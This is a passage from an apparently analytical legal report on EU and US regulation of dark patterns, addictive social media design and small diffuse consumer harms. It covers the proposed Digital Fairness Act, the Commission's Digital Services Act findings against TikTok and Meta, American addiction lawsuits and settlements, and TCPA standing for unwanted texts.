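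The act would also change who counts as vulnerable. Article 5(3) would refer to disability, age, credulity, or a specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement, instead of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". This wording would give someone who has just lost a partner or a job a better claim to protection, but probably not someone who is merely bored or a little lonely.

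### Dark patterns

Article 10 would ban traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to ..." or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that deception and manipulation are kinds of material distortion, so an authority would still need evidence of a design's likely effect on consumers.

It would not need such evidence for the ten dark patterns that the act would ban in all circumstances. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes most of them, including false claims that a product is scarce or popular, default options that add paid extras, confusing double negatives, and choices that are disproportionately difficult to refuse or change. Traders also could not present not buying as the wrong decision or keep asking people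 to reconsider a decision they have made. The Commission could add patterns to this list without the full legislative process.

Several of these bans would apply to the methods in the Amazon Prime case. The American settlement left open whether three requests to confirm a cancellation are too many. The proposed act would ban repeated requests to reconsider, and National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* suggests that the legality of even standard "are you sure?" messages would be uncertain. Services would need a clearly visible button for ending the contract. A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the provider sent a reminder and the customer expressly agreed to continue.

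Like ROSCA, the American statute on online subscriptions, these rules prohibit conduct whether or not anyone loses money. Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the new chapter on digital fairness unfair in itself. An authority would not have to show that the breach was likely to distort the average consumer's decision, according to National Law Review. This helps most with rules that describe a specific feature or duty, but less with a new design that is not on any list, because Article 10 has its own test of likely effect.

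### Addictive features and the right to switch them off

According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act is a separate proposal on children's online safety that the Commission published in September 2026.

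Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would apply to services whose design is intended to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be expected to do so. As Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) sets out, adults would have the right to switch off four kinds of feature:

- automatic play, or content that continues without regular stopping points
- notifications unconnected to the user's own activity
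- rewards for using a service at set times or more often, such as streaks
- features that simulate personal relationships

The article covers features that encourage excessive use, as well as the excessive spending mentioned in some press reports on the Commission's announcement. It could therefore apply to a free app that takes up only users' time.

The proposal does not define "compulsive" or "excessive". National Law Review expects a company's own records to decide many cases, because a company that tested whether a feature increased time spent can hardly argue that the effect was unforeseeable. That is a good point about foreseeability, but it does not establish how much use is excessive. A feature that foreseeably adds five minutes a week to each person's use may never bring anyone to a level that a court would call excessive.

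This could exclude diffuse harm in the strict sense. The article requires no proof of harm, but its wording fits uncontrolled use, which a tactic that takes a little time from everyone does not obviously cause. If a service does meet the test, every adult user would get the off-switch, including people who lose only a few minutes. A regulator would not have to identify which users had a problem.

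The proposal's rules on addictive design contain nothing like the AI Act's requirement of significant harm. The proposal does include a harm test in Article 13, which would ban personalised prices that are "reasonably likely to cause harm" to people whom the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable. The harm does not have to be significant, so a modest overcharge might be enough. But the ban would not protect an ordinary adult who paid five euros more because of their profile.

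### Stricter rules for minors

Under the Digital Fairness Act, the four kinds of addictive feature should not be available to minors at all. Social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, AI companions and general chatbots would follow the KIDS Act's rules on this point instead, so the provision would mainly affect other services, such as streaming or language-learning apps.

The act would also stop companies from offering minors "loot boxes" (paid items with random contents) or purchases that players need to win or make progress. Virtual currencies that cost real money would be off for minors until a parent approved them. If such a rule had applied to Apple's App Store in 2011, a four-year-old could not have bought "gold" in Dragon Story just because a parent had recently typed a password.

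These protections apply if a company directs its service at minors or knows "with reasonable certainty" that minors use it. An age rating, account data or marketing with characters that appeal to children can be evidence of this. National Law Review notes that a company might have to accept that some of its users are minors without being able to tell which ones. The proposal does not require age checks or provide a way to carry them out. Companies could avoid the problem by making one design that is safe for everyone, which would give adults the children's protections too.

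### Fines of up to 6%, and what counts as large

The Commission currently helps national consumer authorities coordinate their cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) explains. A second proposal, published the same day, would revise the regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities so that the Commission could investigate the largest cases and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

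According to National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*, a case would qualify only if the practice harms consumers' collective interests, or is likely to, in at least 18 of the 27 member states, and those states together contain at least two-thirds of the EU's population. Small and medium-sized companies are excluded.

This test measures how widely a practice has spread across countries, not how much harm it does. A company could cost people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain billions of euros without meeting the test, because four countries are too few. A company that took one euro from a few thousand people in each of 20 countries might meet it if those countries were populous enough. The population figure counts everyone who lives there, whether or not they have used the service.

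The two-thirds rule is a reasonable way to divide work between Brussels and national authorities. A case in four countries can stay with those countries, and a popular app will usually have users in all 27. The rule also allows an investigation to begin without an estimate of the total loss. But it decides only who may act, and the Digital Fairness Act or another consumer law must still determine whether the company has done anything wrong.

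The maximum fines would differ greatly. If a company had worldwide sales of 10 billion euros, including 1 billion in the countries concerned, the Commission could fine it up to 600 million euros. National authorities in a coordinated case could fine it up to 40 million euros if their laws set the lowest maximum that the EU allows.

A Commission decision could also help people recover small losses. If the Commission found a breach, national courts would have to accept that finding when consumers sued the same company over the same practice. This would spare claimants from proving the breach, which is often the most expensive part of a case. They would still have to show their own losses, which is very difficult for someone whose loss was an evening of their time.

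### Off-switches or safe defaults

The main political dispute is whether addictive features should be on by default for adults, with an option to turn them off, or off by default until users turn them on. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called the Commission's choice of an off-switch a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times. The Belgian Socialist Kathleen Van Brempt objected that companies would hide the switch in their settings and leave users with all the responsibility. Her group wants addictive features to work only after a user has expressly agreed to them.

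European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had proposed much the same before the act came out. Its *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), EDRi's policy adviser, Domínguez de Olazábal, welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. She also notes that the Commission estimates its proposals could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer harm a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time.

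Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, defended the off-switch as proportionate. She said that capturing attention is part of companies' business plans, that many consumers want these features, and that "for adults, we want choice and transparency."

Virkkunen is right that many people like autoplay, and switching it off by default would inconvenience them. But if the switch is easy to find, each of them can turn it back on once, which takes a few seconds. The stronger argument for safe defaults is that people who miss autoplay will know to turn it on, while those who stay up ten minutes later because of it may never make the connection, and so have no reason to look for a switch.

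This matters most for small losses. People rarely complain about losing a few dollars, and most of the refunds that Amazon sent to Prime customers went uncollected for months. They probably wouldn't be much more active about changing a setting. In the earlier companion app example, if one user in ten turned off the tactic and those users had lost an average amount of time, about 78 million of the 87 million lost hours would remain. Fewer hours would be lost if heavy users were the most likely to turn it off, which is possible, but they may also find it hardest to do so.

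Article 29 of the proposal partly addresses Van Brempt's worry about hidden switches. It would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness rules, so a company that buried the switch six menus deep would risk breaking it. A company could still comply by offering a visible switch that few people use.

### Objections about overlap

According to EUobserver, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the public consultation before the proposal that existing EU law already deals with these harms. They are partly right, since the Directive bans misleading practices and Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

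But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that the Directive or the EU's data protection law covers. A regulator acting against a shop or streaming service that is not an online platform therefore has to rely on the Directive's general tests. The new Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. It would therefore add a more specific rule for those companies.

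The policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), published six months before the proposal, makes a broader case for new legislation. It argues that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies have far more information and power than their users. If that is right, regulators who enforce the old rules against one design at a time will tend to fall behind, because companies will still have an incentive to invent new designs.

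The objection is stronger when applied to how the new proposals fit together. According to National Law Review, a social network could face three separate tracks of supervision for closely related conduct. Authorities under the KIDS Act would enforce the rules on minors, and those under the Digital Services Act would enforce the rules on addictive design for adults. Consumer authorities or, in the largest cases, the Commission would enforce the remaining rules. A company might reasonably worry that different authorities would reach different conclusions about the same feature.

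ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the category of addictive design itself. Its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence, and that the definition could classify books and television as addictive. He has a point that the words "compulsive" and "excessive" are undefined. But people without a disorder can still waste time they would rather have kept, and the proposed remedy for adults is only a switch. Books also differ from one of the article's targets, content without regular stopping points, because they have chapters.

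The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions, and either could change these provisions. Members of the Parliament who want safe defaults could propose them. If the act passes, companies would have 12 months from its entry into force to comply. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this short for a law that could require them to redesign many websites and apps.

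## Addictive social media feeds under the Digital Services Act and in American courts

The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, but the EU's Digital Services Act already applies to addictive feeds on the largest platforms. In 2026 the European Commission used it to challenge four features of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook: infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling; autoplay, which starts each video without a tap; push notifications, which prompt people to return to the app; and personalised recommender systems, which pick posts by predicting what will hold each user's attention.

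American juries began hearing cases about much the same features that year. The Commission can act on a risk to the public without naming anyone a feed has harmed, but a young American who sues has to prove that she herself was injured. In practice the injury has to be a serious one, such as depression, which leaves out people who have lost only time.

### Article 25 and the duties of the largest platforms

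Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces and sets no minimum harm, so a feed that tricked each user into spending one extra minute on it could breach the ban.

However, Article 25's ban does not apply to practices "covered" by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law, and the Act does not define whether that means every practice within the scope of those laws or only the practices they prohibit. If it means every practice within their scope, Article 25 may apply to very little. The Commission's guidance on the Directive already treats continued scrolling as a transactional decision, so consumer law would cover most designs that keep people scrolling. Manipulative feeds would still be regulated, but by consumer authorities under the Directive's own tests.

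The Commission has based its addictive-feed cases on Articles 34 and 35 instead. These apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. Under Article 34, a company must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, which can include changing the interface or the recommender system.

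The threshold of 45 million is based on how many people use a service, not how much it harms them. The companion app in the earlier example, with 20 million users, would fall well below it, even though those users lose 87 million hours a year to the app. User numbers are still a sensible basis for the strictest duties, because the same small flaw does more damage on a larger service, and a larger company can better afford to look for it.

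### Systemic risk and the ordinary user

Article 34 of the Act lists the kinds of systemic risk that companies must assess, though the Act does not define the term. The most relevant to addictive feeds are negative effects on the protection of public health and of minors, and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being".

Suppose infinite scroll adds one minute a day to each person's use of a platform with 45 million users. Together they lose about 274 million hours a year, but each loses only about six, which is hardly a serious consequence for anyone's well-being. If the minute came out of sleep, though, the Commission could argue that this affected public health, and the article does not require effects on public health to be "serious". Public health specialists routinely add up slight effects across a population. If the minute came out of reading or talking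 to a friend, the loss would be much harder to fit into any of the Act's categories.

The preamble gives some support for counting small harms. Recital 79 suggests that companies consider whether a negative impact can affect a large number of people, along with how severe, likely and reversible it is. The number of people affected can therefore help make a risk significant in the first place, whereas the AI Act leaves this open. Recital 83 also mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

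A company breaks these rules by failing to assess a risk properly or to do enough about it. The Commission does not have to find a victim, prove that a feature caused a particular illness or estimate a total loss. This approach suits small harms to many users, because good evidence of harm across all users can exist even though the evidence about each one is weak.

### The findings on TikTok and Meta

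On 6 February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design breached the Act. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how its design could harm users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission said that constantly supplying new videos "rewards" users and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. It also thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

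TikTok already offered tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission considered them too easy to dismiss. Parental controls might not work well either, because parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting the recommender system, and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

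A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

On 10 July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Meta (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Some of Meta's protections were on by default for teenagers, but users could easily dismiss those too. The Commission also thought that Meta had ignored information about minors' use at night and about how optimising short videos and "stories" could lead to excessive use. It called for Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll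 by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Meta replied that the findings did not accurately reflect the significant steps it had taken to protect teenagers (CNBC, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026).

These changes would affect everyone who uses the feeds, including people who lose only a few minutes a week. They would also go further than the off-switch for adults that the Commission proposed in the Digital Fairness Act four months later. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since the findings concern particular companies and rest on evidence from those companies' files. But the Commission concluded that people dismiss optional tools on Instagram, so it needs a good explanation of why adults would make better use of an off-switch.

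In both cases the Commission treated time spent as a sign of harm, not as the harm itself. It looked at late-night use because it may indicate compulsion or damage to health. An adult who spends twenty unwanted minutes on Instagram every lunchtime, and is otherwise fine, would not obviously contribute to the risk the Commission described.

In September the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier did put a figure on the time, saying that children spend five hours a day on social media, which he equated to 20 years of their lives (Eunews, 2026). Five hours a day adds up to 20 years only over a span of 96 years. Between the ages of 10 and 18 it adds up to about 20 months, which is still a lot. Regnier was also adding up one child's hours over time, not the hours of many children.

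### Cases that are still open

On 6 November 2026 the Commission added preliminary findings about "rabbit holes" in TikTok's "For You" feed, in which the recommender system responds to a user's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, the Commission says repeated exposure to videos on depression, isolation and body image may increase anxiety, lower self-esteem or make existing eating disorders worse. Such harm accumulates over time and falls most heavily on people who are already unwell. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

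None of these findings is final. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply, and can offer commitments to change their services. According to Eunews, Regnier said in September that the Commission had received nothing satisfactory that would let it close the case. If the Commission confirms its views, it can issue a decision and a fine that reflects the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. The number of users affected is not a listed factor, though it could presumably bear on gravity.

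Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta findings as contestable and the move as largely strategic and symbolic. The Commission's case does have weak points. The Act mentions addictive design only in its preamble, not in its articles, and "autopilot mode" is not a diagnosis. It is also unclear how much less engaging a recommender system must become before the remaining risk is acceptable. But Article 35 expressly allows for changes to design and recommender systems, so the Commission is not inventing a new kind of remedy.

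After Meta settled with American states in August, 52 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission's president to complain that American courts had secured protections for children faster. Regnier answered that the American case had taken three years and "will take effect in ten", while the Commission had reached the same conclusions in two. The comparison is unfair because Meta has to change its apps within months, and the ten years are the period over which it pays. The Commission's conclusions are preliminary findings, which do not oblige a company to change anything.

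### The verdict in Los Angeles

The first personal injury case over addictive design to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. She had used social media compulsively as a small child and blamed the apps for her depression and anxiety. NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's owner, had settled before the trial.

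The jury found negligence. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. She does not need to show that the feed harmed anyone else, and showing that it wasted a little of everybody's time would not be enough. Lawyers in this litigation focus on the apps' design because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

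In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google have said they plan to appeal.

No other individual case has produced a verdict. The next plaintiff, known as R.K.C., settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then withdrew the remaining claims against Meta, according to HeadTopics' *Snap settles social media addiction trial days after Meta*. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., were due to go to trial together in the autumn. They alleged that autoplay and infinite scroll caused compulsive habits that led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. Meta settled first with S.J. and then, after jury selection had begun, with K.D.B., according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression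 trial* (2026). Snap settled with both on 2 November, two days before opening statements.

By settling, the companies avoid having their executives testify and their internal documents become public. Settlements also leave one jury's verdict as the only one so far on whether these features were negligent, and give appeals courts fewer chances to resolve the legal questions.

The settlement amounts suggest what kind of injury makes such a case worth bringing. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites Bloomberg's reporting that other settlements ranged from $2 million to $2.5 million and that about 9,800 personal injury cases were pending against the four companies. About 2,000 of those come from school districts, so at most about 7,800 concern individuals. Even if only 20 million young Americans use the apps, fewer than one in 2,500 is suing. The rest include many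 who like the apps, some who are badly affected but have not sued, and probably very many who spend more time scrolling than they would like. That last group has no realistic claim, because American courts generally do not award negligence damages for lost leisure alone.

### A school district's costs

School districts have sued over harm to many children in a single claim. The first district chosen for trial was Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, which has about 1,600 students. It accused social media companies of addicting children and causing anxiety, depression and self-harm, according to JURIST's *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children’s mental health* (2026). It sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counteract the mental health and learning problems it blamed on social media.

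That is about $2,500 per student per year. A family would struggle to prove that an app had caused $2,500 in damage to a child who was merely tired and distracted in class. A district can instead present the cost of extra staff and services for all its students as its own loss. This method leaves out a student's lost evenings unless they lead to something the school has to pay for.

All four companies settled before the trial for a total of about $27 million, without admitting liability, according to Jones's Reuters report on the records. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube a little over $2 million. The total was 8% more than the district's annual budget, according to The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget*. More than 1,300 other districts had filed similar suits. Because Breathitt's case never went to trial,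 no jury has yet decided whether a district can recover costs of this kind.

### New Mexico and the comparison with pollution

Unlike school districts, states can seek penalties as well as costs. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law, in a case that covered the sexual exploitation of children as well as mental health. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. The state's lawyer multiplied that by two types of violation and by an estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18, and asked the jury for more than $2 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

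In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken the law, and the penalty came to $375 million. *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta* (Koch, 2026) reports that this was $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations, about 18% of the number the state used to calculate its request. The jury evidently accepted that there were tens of thousands of violations but did not assume two for every young user in the state.

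In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the public nuisance claim without the jury. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine covering conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe reasonably clean air. Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to the pollution factories emit. He found that the harm spreads beyond the apps to the rest of the internet and the real world, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*.

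The comparison seems to suit diffuse harm. A factory that makes the air slightly worse for a whole town can be a public nuisance even if no resident could prove an illness. But Biedscheid did not have to rely on slight harms, and the money he awarded is mostly for serious ones. Of the $567 million that Meta must pay into a fund, $420 million is for treatment programmes for young people, according to KTVU's *California, states seek $1.4 trillion*. The rest will pay for prevention, screening and other support over five years. A teenager who loses sleep but needs no treatment adds little to a sum calculated this way.

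Biedscheid also limited teenagers in New Mexico to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. He refused the state's request for changes to Meta's algorithms. Meta said it would appeal.

### Penalties multiplied by the number of users

In the largest American case, a coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children and misled the public about the risks. They and other states also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

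California's lawyer Megan O'Neill told the jury that the case was "not about any individual person or kid", according to AP's *Meta Platforms faces pivotal trial as opening statements begin in California*. The states therefore didn't need a plaintiff like K.G.M., but they still relied on evidence of illness. When the trial opened, the California Attorney General said excessive time online was associated with depression, anxiety, eating disorders and interference with learning and daily life. As in the European cases, time spent online mattered mainly because of the harms it might lead to.

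The states calculated the penalties by multiplying the fines set by state law by an estimate of how many young users Meta's conduct had affected, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Says States Seek $1.4 Trillion in Penalties* (2026). Meta said the total could reach $1.4 trillion, almost the entire value of the company. Because this method doesn't measure how much each user lost, a 15-year-old who looked at Instagram once a week could add as much to the total as one who developed an eating disorder.

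Meta objected that the states had counted some users twice and included people who might never have encountered the disputed features, according to JURIST's *Meta says state AGs seek $1.4T over youth safety claims* (2026). The second objection is reasonable for a feature like an appearance filter, which many people never use, but much weaker for the main feed, which is hard to avoid.

Meta also argued that each penalty had to correspond to a "separate, affirmative act" of wrongdoing. If a company publishes one misleading statement and ten million teenagers see it, that would be one violation under Meta's approach but could be ten million under the states'. Counting by act would make the maximum penalty the same for a tiny website and for Instagram, which can't be right if the aim is to deter harm at scale. But counting by user can produce penalties unrelated to the damage. Meta pointed out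 that the tobacco industry's settlement with the states totalled $206 billion, about a seventh of $1.4 trillion, and that the US Constitution forbids penalties wholly disproportionate to the offence.

A later filing by the states took account of the number of young users, the time they spent on the platforms and Meta's profits, according to MLex's *US states propose penalty, disgorgement from Meta in social media case* (2026). This is the closest the American cases have come to including users' hours in a calculation. The states were also seeking disgorgement, which makes a company give up what it earned through wrongdoing, so they may have used the hours to estimate Meta's gain rather than the users' loss. By the time the case ended, the four states were seeking about $200 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta to pay up to $17.1 billion in settlement* (2026).

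In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, The Korea Times reports. That is more than the combined amount Meta agreed to pay nearly all the other states over harm to teenagers. Meta said it would appeal.

### What the settlement changes

Meta settled the Oakland case on 26 August, a little over a week into the trial. It denies the allegations but agreed to pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. The last $5 billion depends on its main competitors reaching similar settlements. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general who support the deal, which required court approval. Texas made a separate agreement, and the two together are worth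 about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, rejected the payouts as "peanuts" and promised to see Meta at trial.

Under the settlement, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. If competing platforms agree to similar terms, the limit will fall to one hour and the block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets making the stricter limits depend on competitors as an attempt to reduce the commercial harm to Meta if the others do not join.

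A two-hour limit helps the heaviest users most. Someone who would otherwise spend five hours a day on Instagram spends three fewer, but someone who spends fifty minutes and meant to spend forty is unaffected. One measure in the settlement could also help the second user. Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* reports that Meta must interrupt young people with a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Whether the pauses work will depend on how easily people can dismiss them. The Commission's complaint about Meta's existing tools was that they were easy to dismiss.

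The settlement leaves the personalised feed on by default, though teenagers can choose one without personalisation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, welcomed the default time limits but criticised the feed setting, because optional safety tools often reach only a small fraction of the young people they are meant to protect.

Adults get none of these time limits or pauses. The Commission's demands are broader in this respect, since turning off infinite scroll and autoplay by default would affect adults as well as minors. But Meta has agreed to the American measures and is still contesting the European ones.

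## Unwanted messages and private claims for small losses

An American who receives one unwanted marketing text may be able to claim $500 under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which Congress passed in 1991 to deal with automated sales calls and junk faxes. The text takes only a few seconds to read and delete, whereas a teenager who loses an hour a day to a social media feed usually has no legal claim for that time.

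### Five hundred dollars for a few seconds

The act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, gives people who receive such calls two main ways to sue. One, section 227(b), covers calls a company makes to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, using an automatic dialling system or a recorded voice. The recipient can claim their actual monetary loss or $500 for each violation, whichever is greater. If the company broke the law knowingly, the court can triple the award.

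Section 227(c)(5) covers calls that break the do-not-call rules, such as sales calls to a number on the national Do Not Call Registry. It applies only if someone has received more than one call on behalf of the same company within 12 months. It allows up to $500 per violation, again tripled for knowing violations. A company has a defence if it took due care to prevent such calls.

A company that uses an automatic dialling system to text a million people once without their consent could owe $500 million under Section 227(b), or $1.5 billion if it acted knowingly. If each person spends five seconds on the text, they lose about 1,400 hours in total. At the wage Wright used in the Apple case, about $24 an hour, that time is worth roughly $33,000, or three cents per person. The fixed sum of $500 per text is about 15,000 times as much. Under Section 227(c)(5), the company would owe nothing, because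 nobody received a second message.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Ernest Hollings, hoped that people would sue in small claims courts without a lawyer. Hardly anyone would do that to recover three cents for lost time, and Congress did not base the $500 on the value of that time.

A single call might also lead to more than one award. In the U.S. District Court case *Noviello v. Adam Wines Consulting LLC* (2023), the claimant argued for separate awards when a call breaks both the national registry rules and the rules on companies' own do-not-call lists. If that is right, a caller could owe up to $1,000 for one call, or $3,000 if the caller acted knowingly.

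### Is one text an injury?

Even if a statute entitles people to $500, they need standing to sue in federal court. Standing requires a concrete injury, because the US Constitution limits federal courts to real "cases" and "controversies".

John Salcedo received one promotional text from a lawyer, Alex Hanna, in August 2016. He said that it had wasted his time, invaded his privacy and made his phone unavailable for other uses, but he did not claim to have lost money, according to Midpage's case summary, *John Salcedo v. Alex Hanna*. In 2019 a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that he had not suffered a concrete injury. It compared the "chirp, buzz, or blink" of a phone to someone briefly waving a flyer in your face on a busy pavement.

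The panel described its assessment as "qualitative, not quantitative", according to JD Supra. That is hard to reconcile with its acceptance that wasted time can be a concrete harm. The same court had already allowed claims over junk faxes, partly because a fax ties up the recipient's machine. If losing a minute of a fax machine's time is a concrete harm but losing a few seconds of a person's time is not, the difference seems quantitative.

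*Salcedo* mattered mostly for its effect on class actions. Defendants used it for four years to defeat proposed classes of people who had each received a single text, according to McGuireWoods' *En Banc 11th Circuit Joins Sister Circuits* (2023).

The full Eleventh Circuit changed the court's position in *Susan Drazen v. Mr. Juan Pinto* (2023), a case in which GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, was accused of making illegal marketing calls and sending illegal texts to about 1.26 million people. Roughly 91,000 of them had received only one text. All twelve judges held that these people had standing too.

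The judges compared the text with "intrusion upon seclusion", an old privacy claim that covers persistent unwanted telephone calls. GoDaddy objected that the intrusion must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and that two or three calls are not enough. The judges answered that the new harm only has to resemble the old one in kind, not in degree. GoDaddy had conceded that thirty unwanted texts in thirty days would be offensive enough. The court called that concession "the whole ballgame" and asked whether twenty-nine texts, or two, would also be enough.

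One could make the same argument against speed limits, which are still useful. The court's stronger point is that Congress may decide how much harm is enough to sue over, if courts have traditionally recognised that kind of harm. In the TCPA, Congress decided that one text could be enough.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had reached the same result in 2021 through different reasoning. It compared an unwanted text to a public nuisance and its sender to someone who illegally emits pollution, National Law Review reports. The comparison suits diffuse harm, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, but the claimant still needed an injury of his own. The court found one in his phone's drained battery and used-up minutes.

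### TransUnion and the people with no injury

The Supreme Court had meanwhile made it harder for large groups to establish standing. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as potential terrorists or drug traffickers, but had sent reports containing that label to other businesses for only 1,853 of them. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, according to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*.

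In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 class members whose misleading reports had been sent to outside businesses had suffered a concrete harm from those reports. The other 6,332 had an alarming error in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. Every class member must have standing to recover damages, so the 6,332 could not rely on the others' injuries. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that violating a right Congress had given to each individual should be enough for standing.

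*TransUnion* and *Drazen* are compatible. Together they require each person to have suffered a certain kind of harm, but a very small amount is enough. A huge claim can therefore rest on a million slight intrusions, but not on a million breaches that affected nobody. Lost time could in principle qualify, especially if it came with an intrusion. The greater obstacle for someone who has lost time to a feed is that Congress has not passed a statute that sets damages for it.

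### Is a text a telephone call?

The main dispute about texts in 2026 is whether they count as "calls" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which Congress passed before anyone had sent a text message. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, later applied them to texts, but in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

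In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a text still counts as a call. In July the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that people cannot sue over texts under Section 227(c)(5), because in 1991 a "telephone call" meant communication by sound. The rulings do not flatly contradict each other. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Holds TCPA Do-Not-Call Claims Do Not Cover Text Messages* (2026) points out that the Ninth Circuit was interpreting Section 227(b), which is worded differently. By late September, 17 federal district courts had sided with the Seventh Circuit, according to a blog for defendants' lawyers on Mondaq.

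Section 227(b) may not help much either. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court read "automatic telephone dialing system" narrowly to mean equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A company that texts its own list of a million customers usually doesn't need such a generator. In Illinois, it could therefore text them every day and face no private claim under the federal act.

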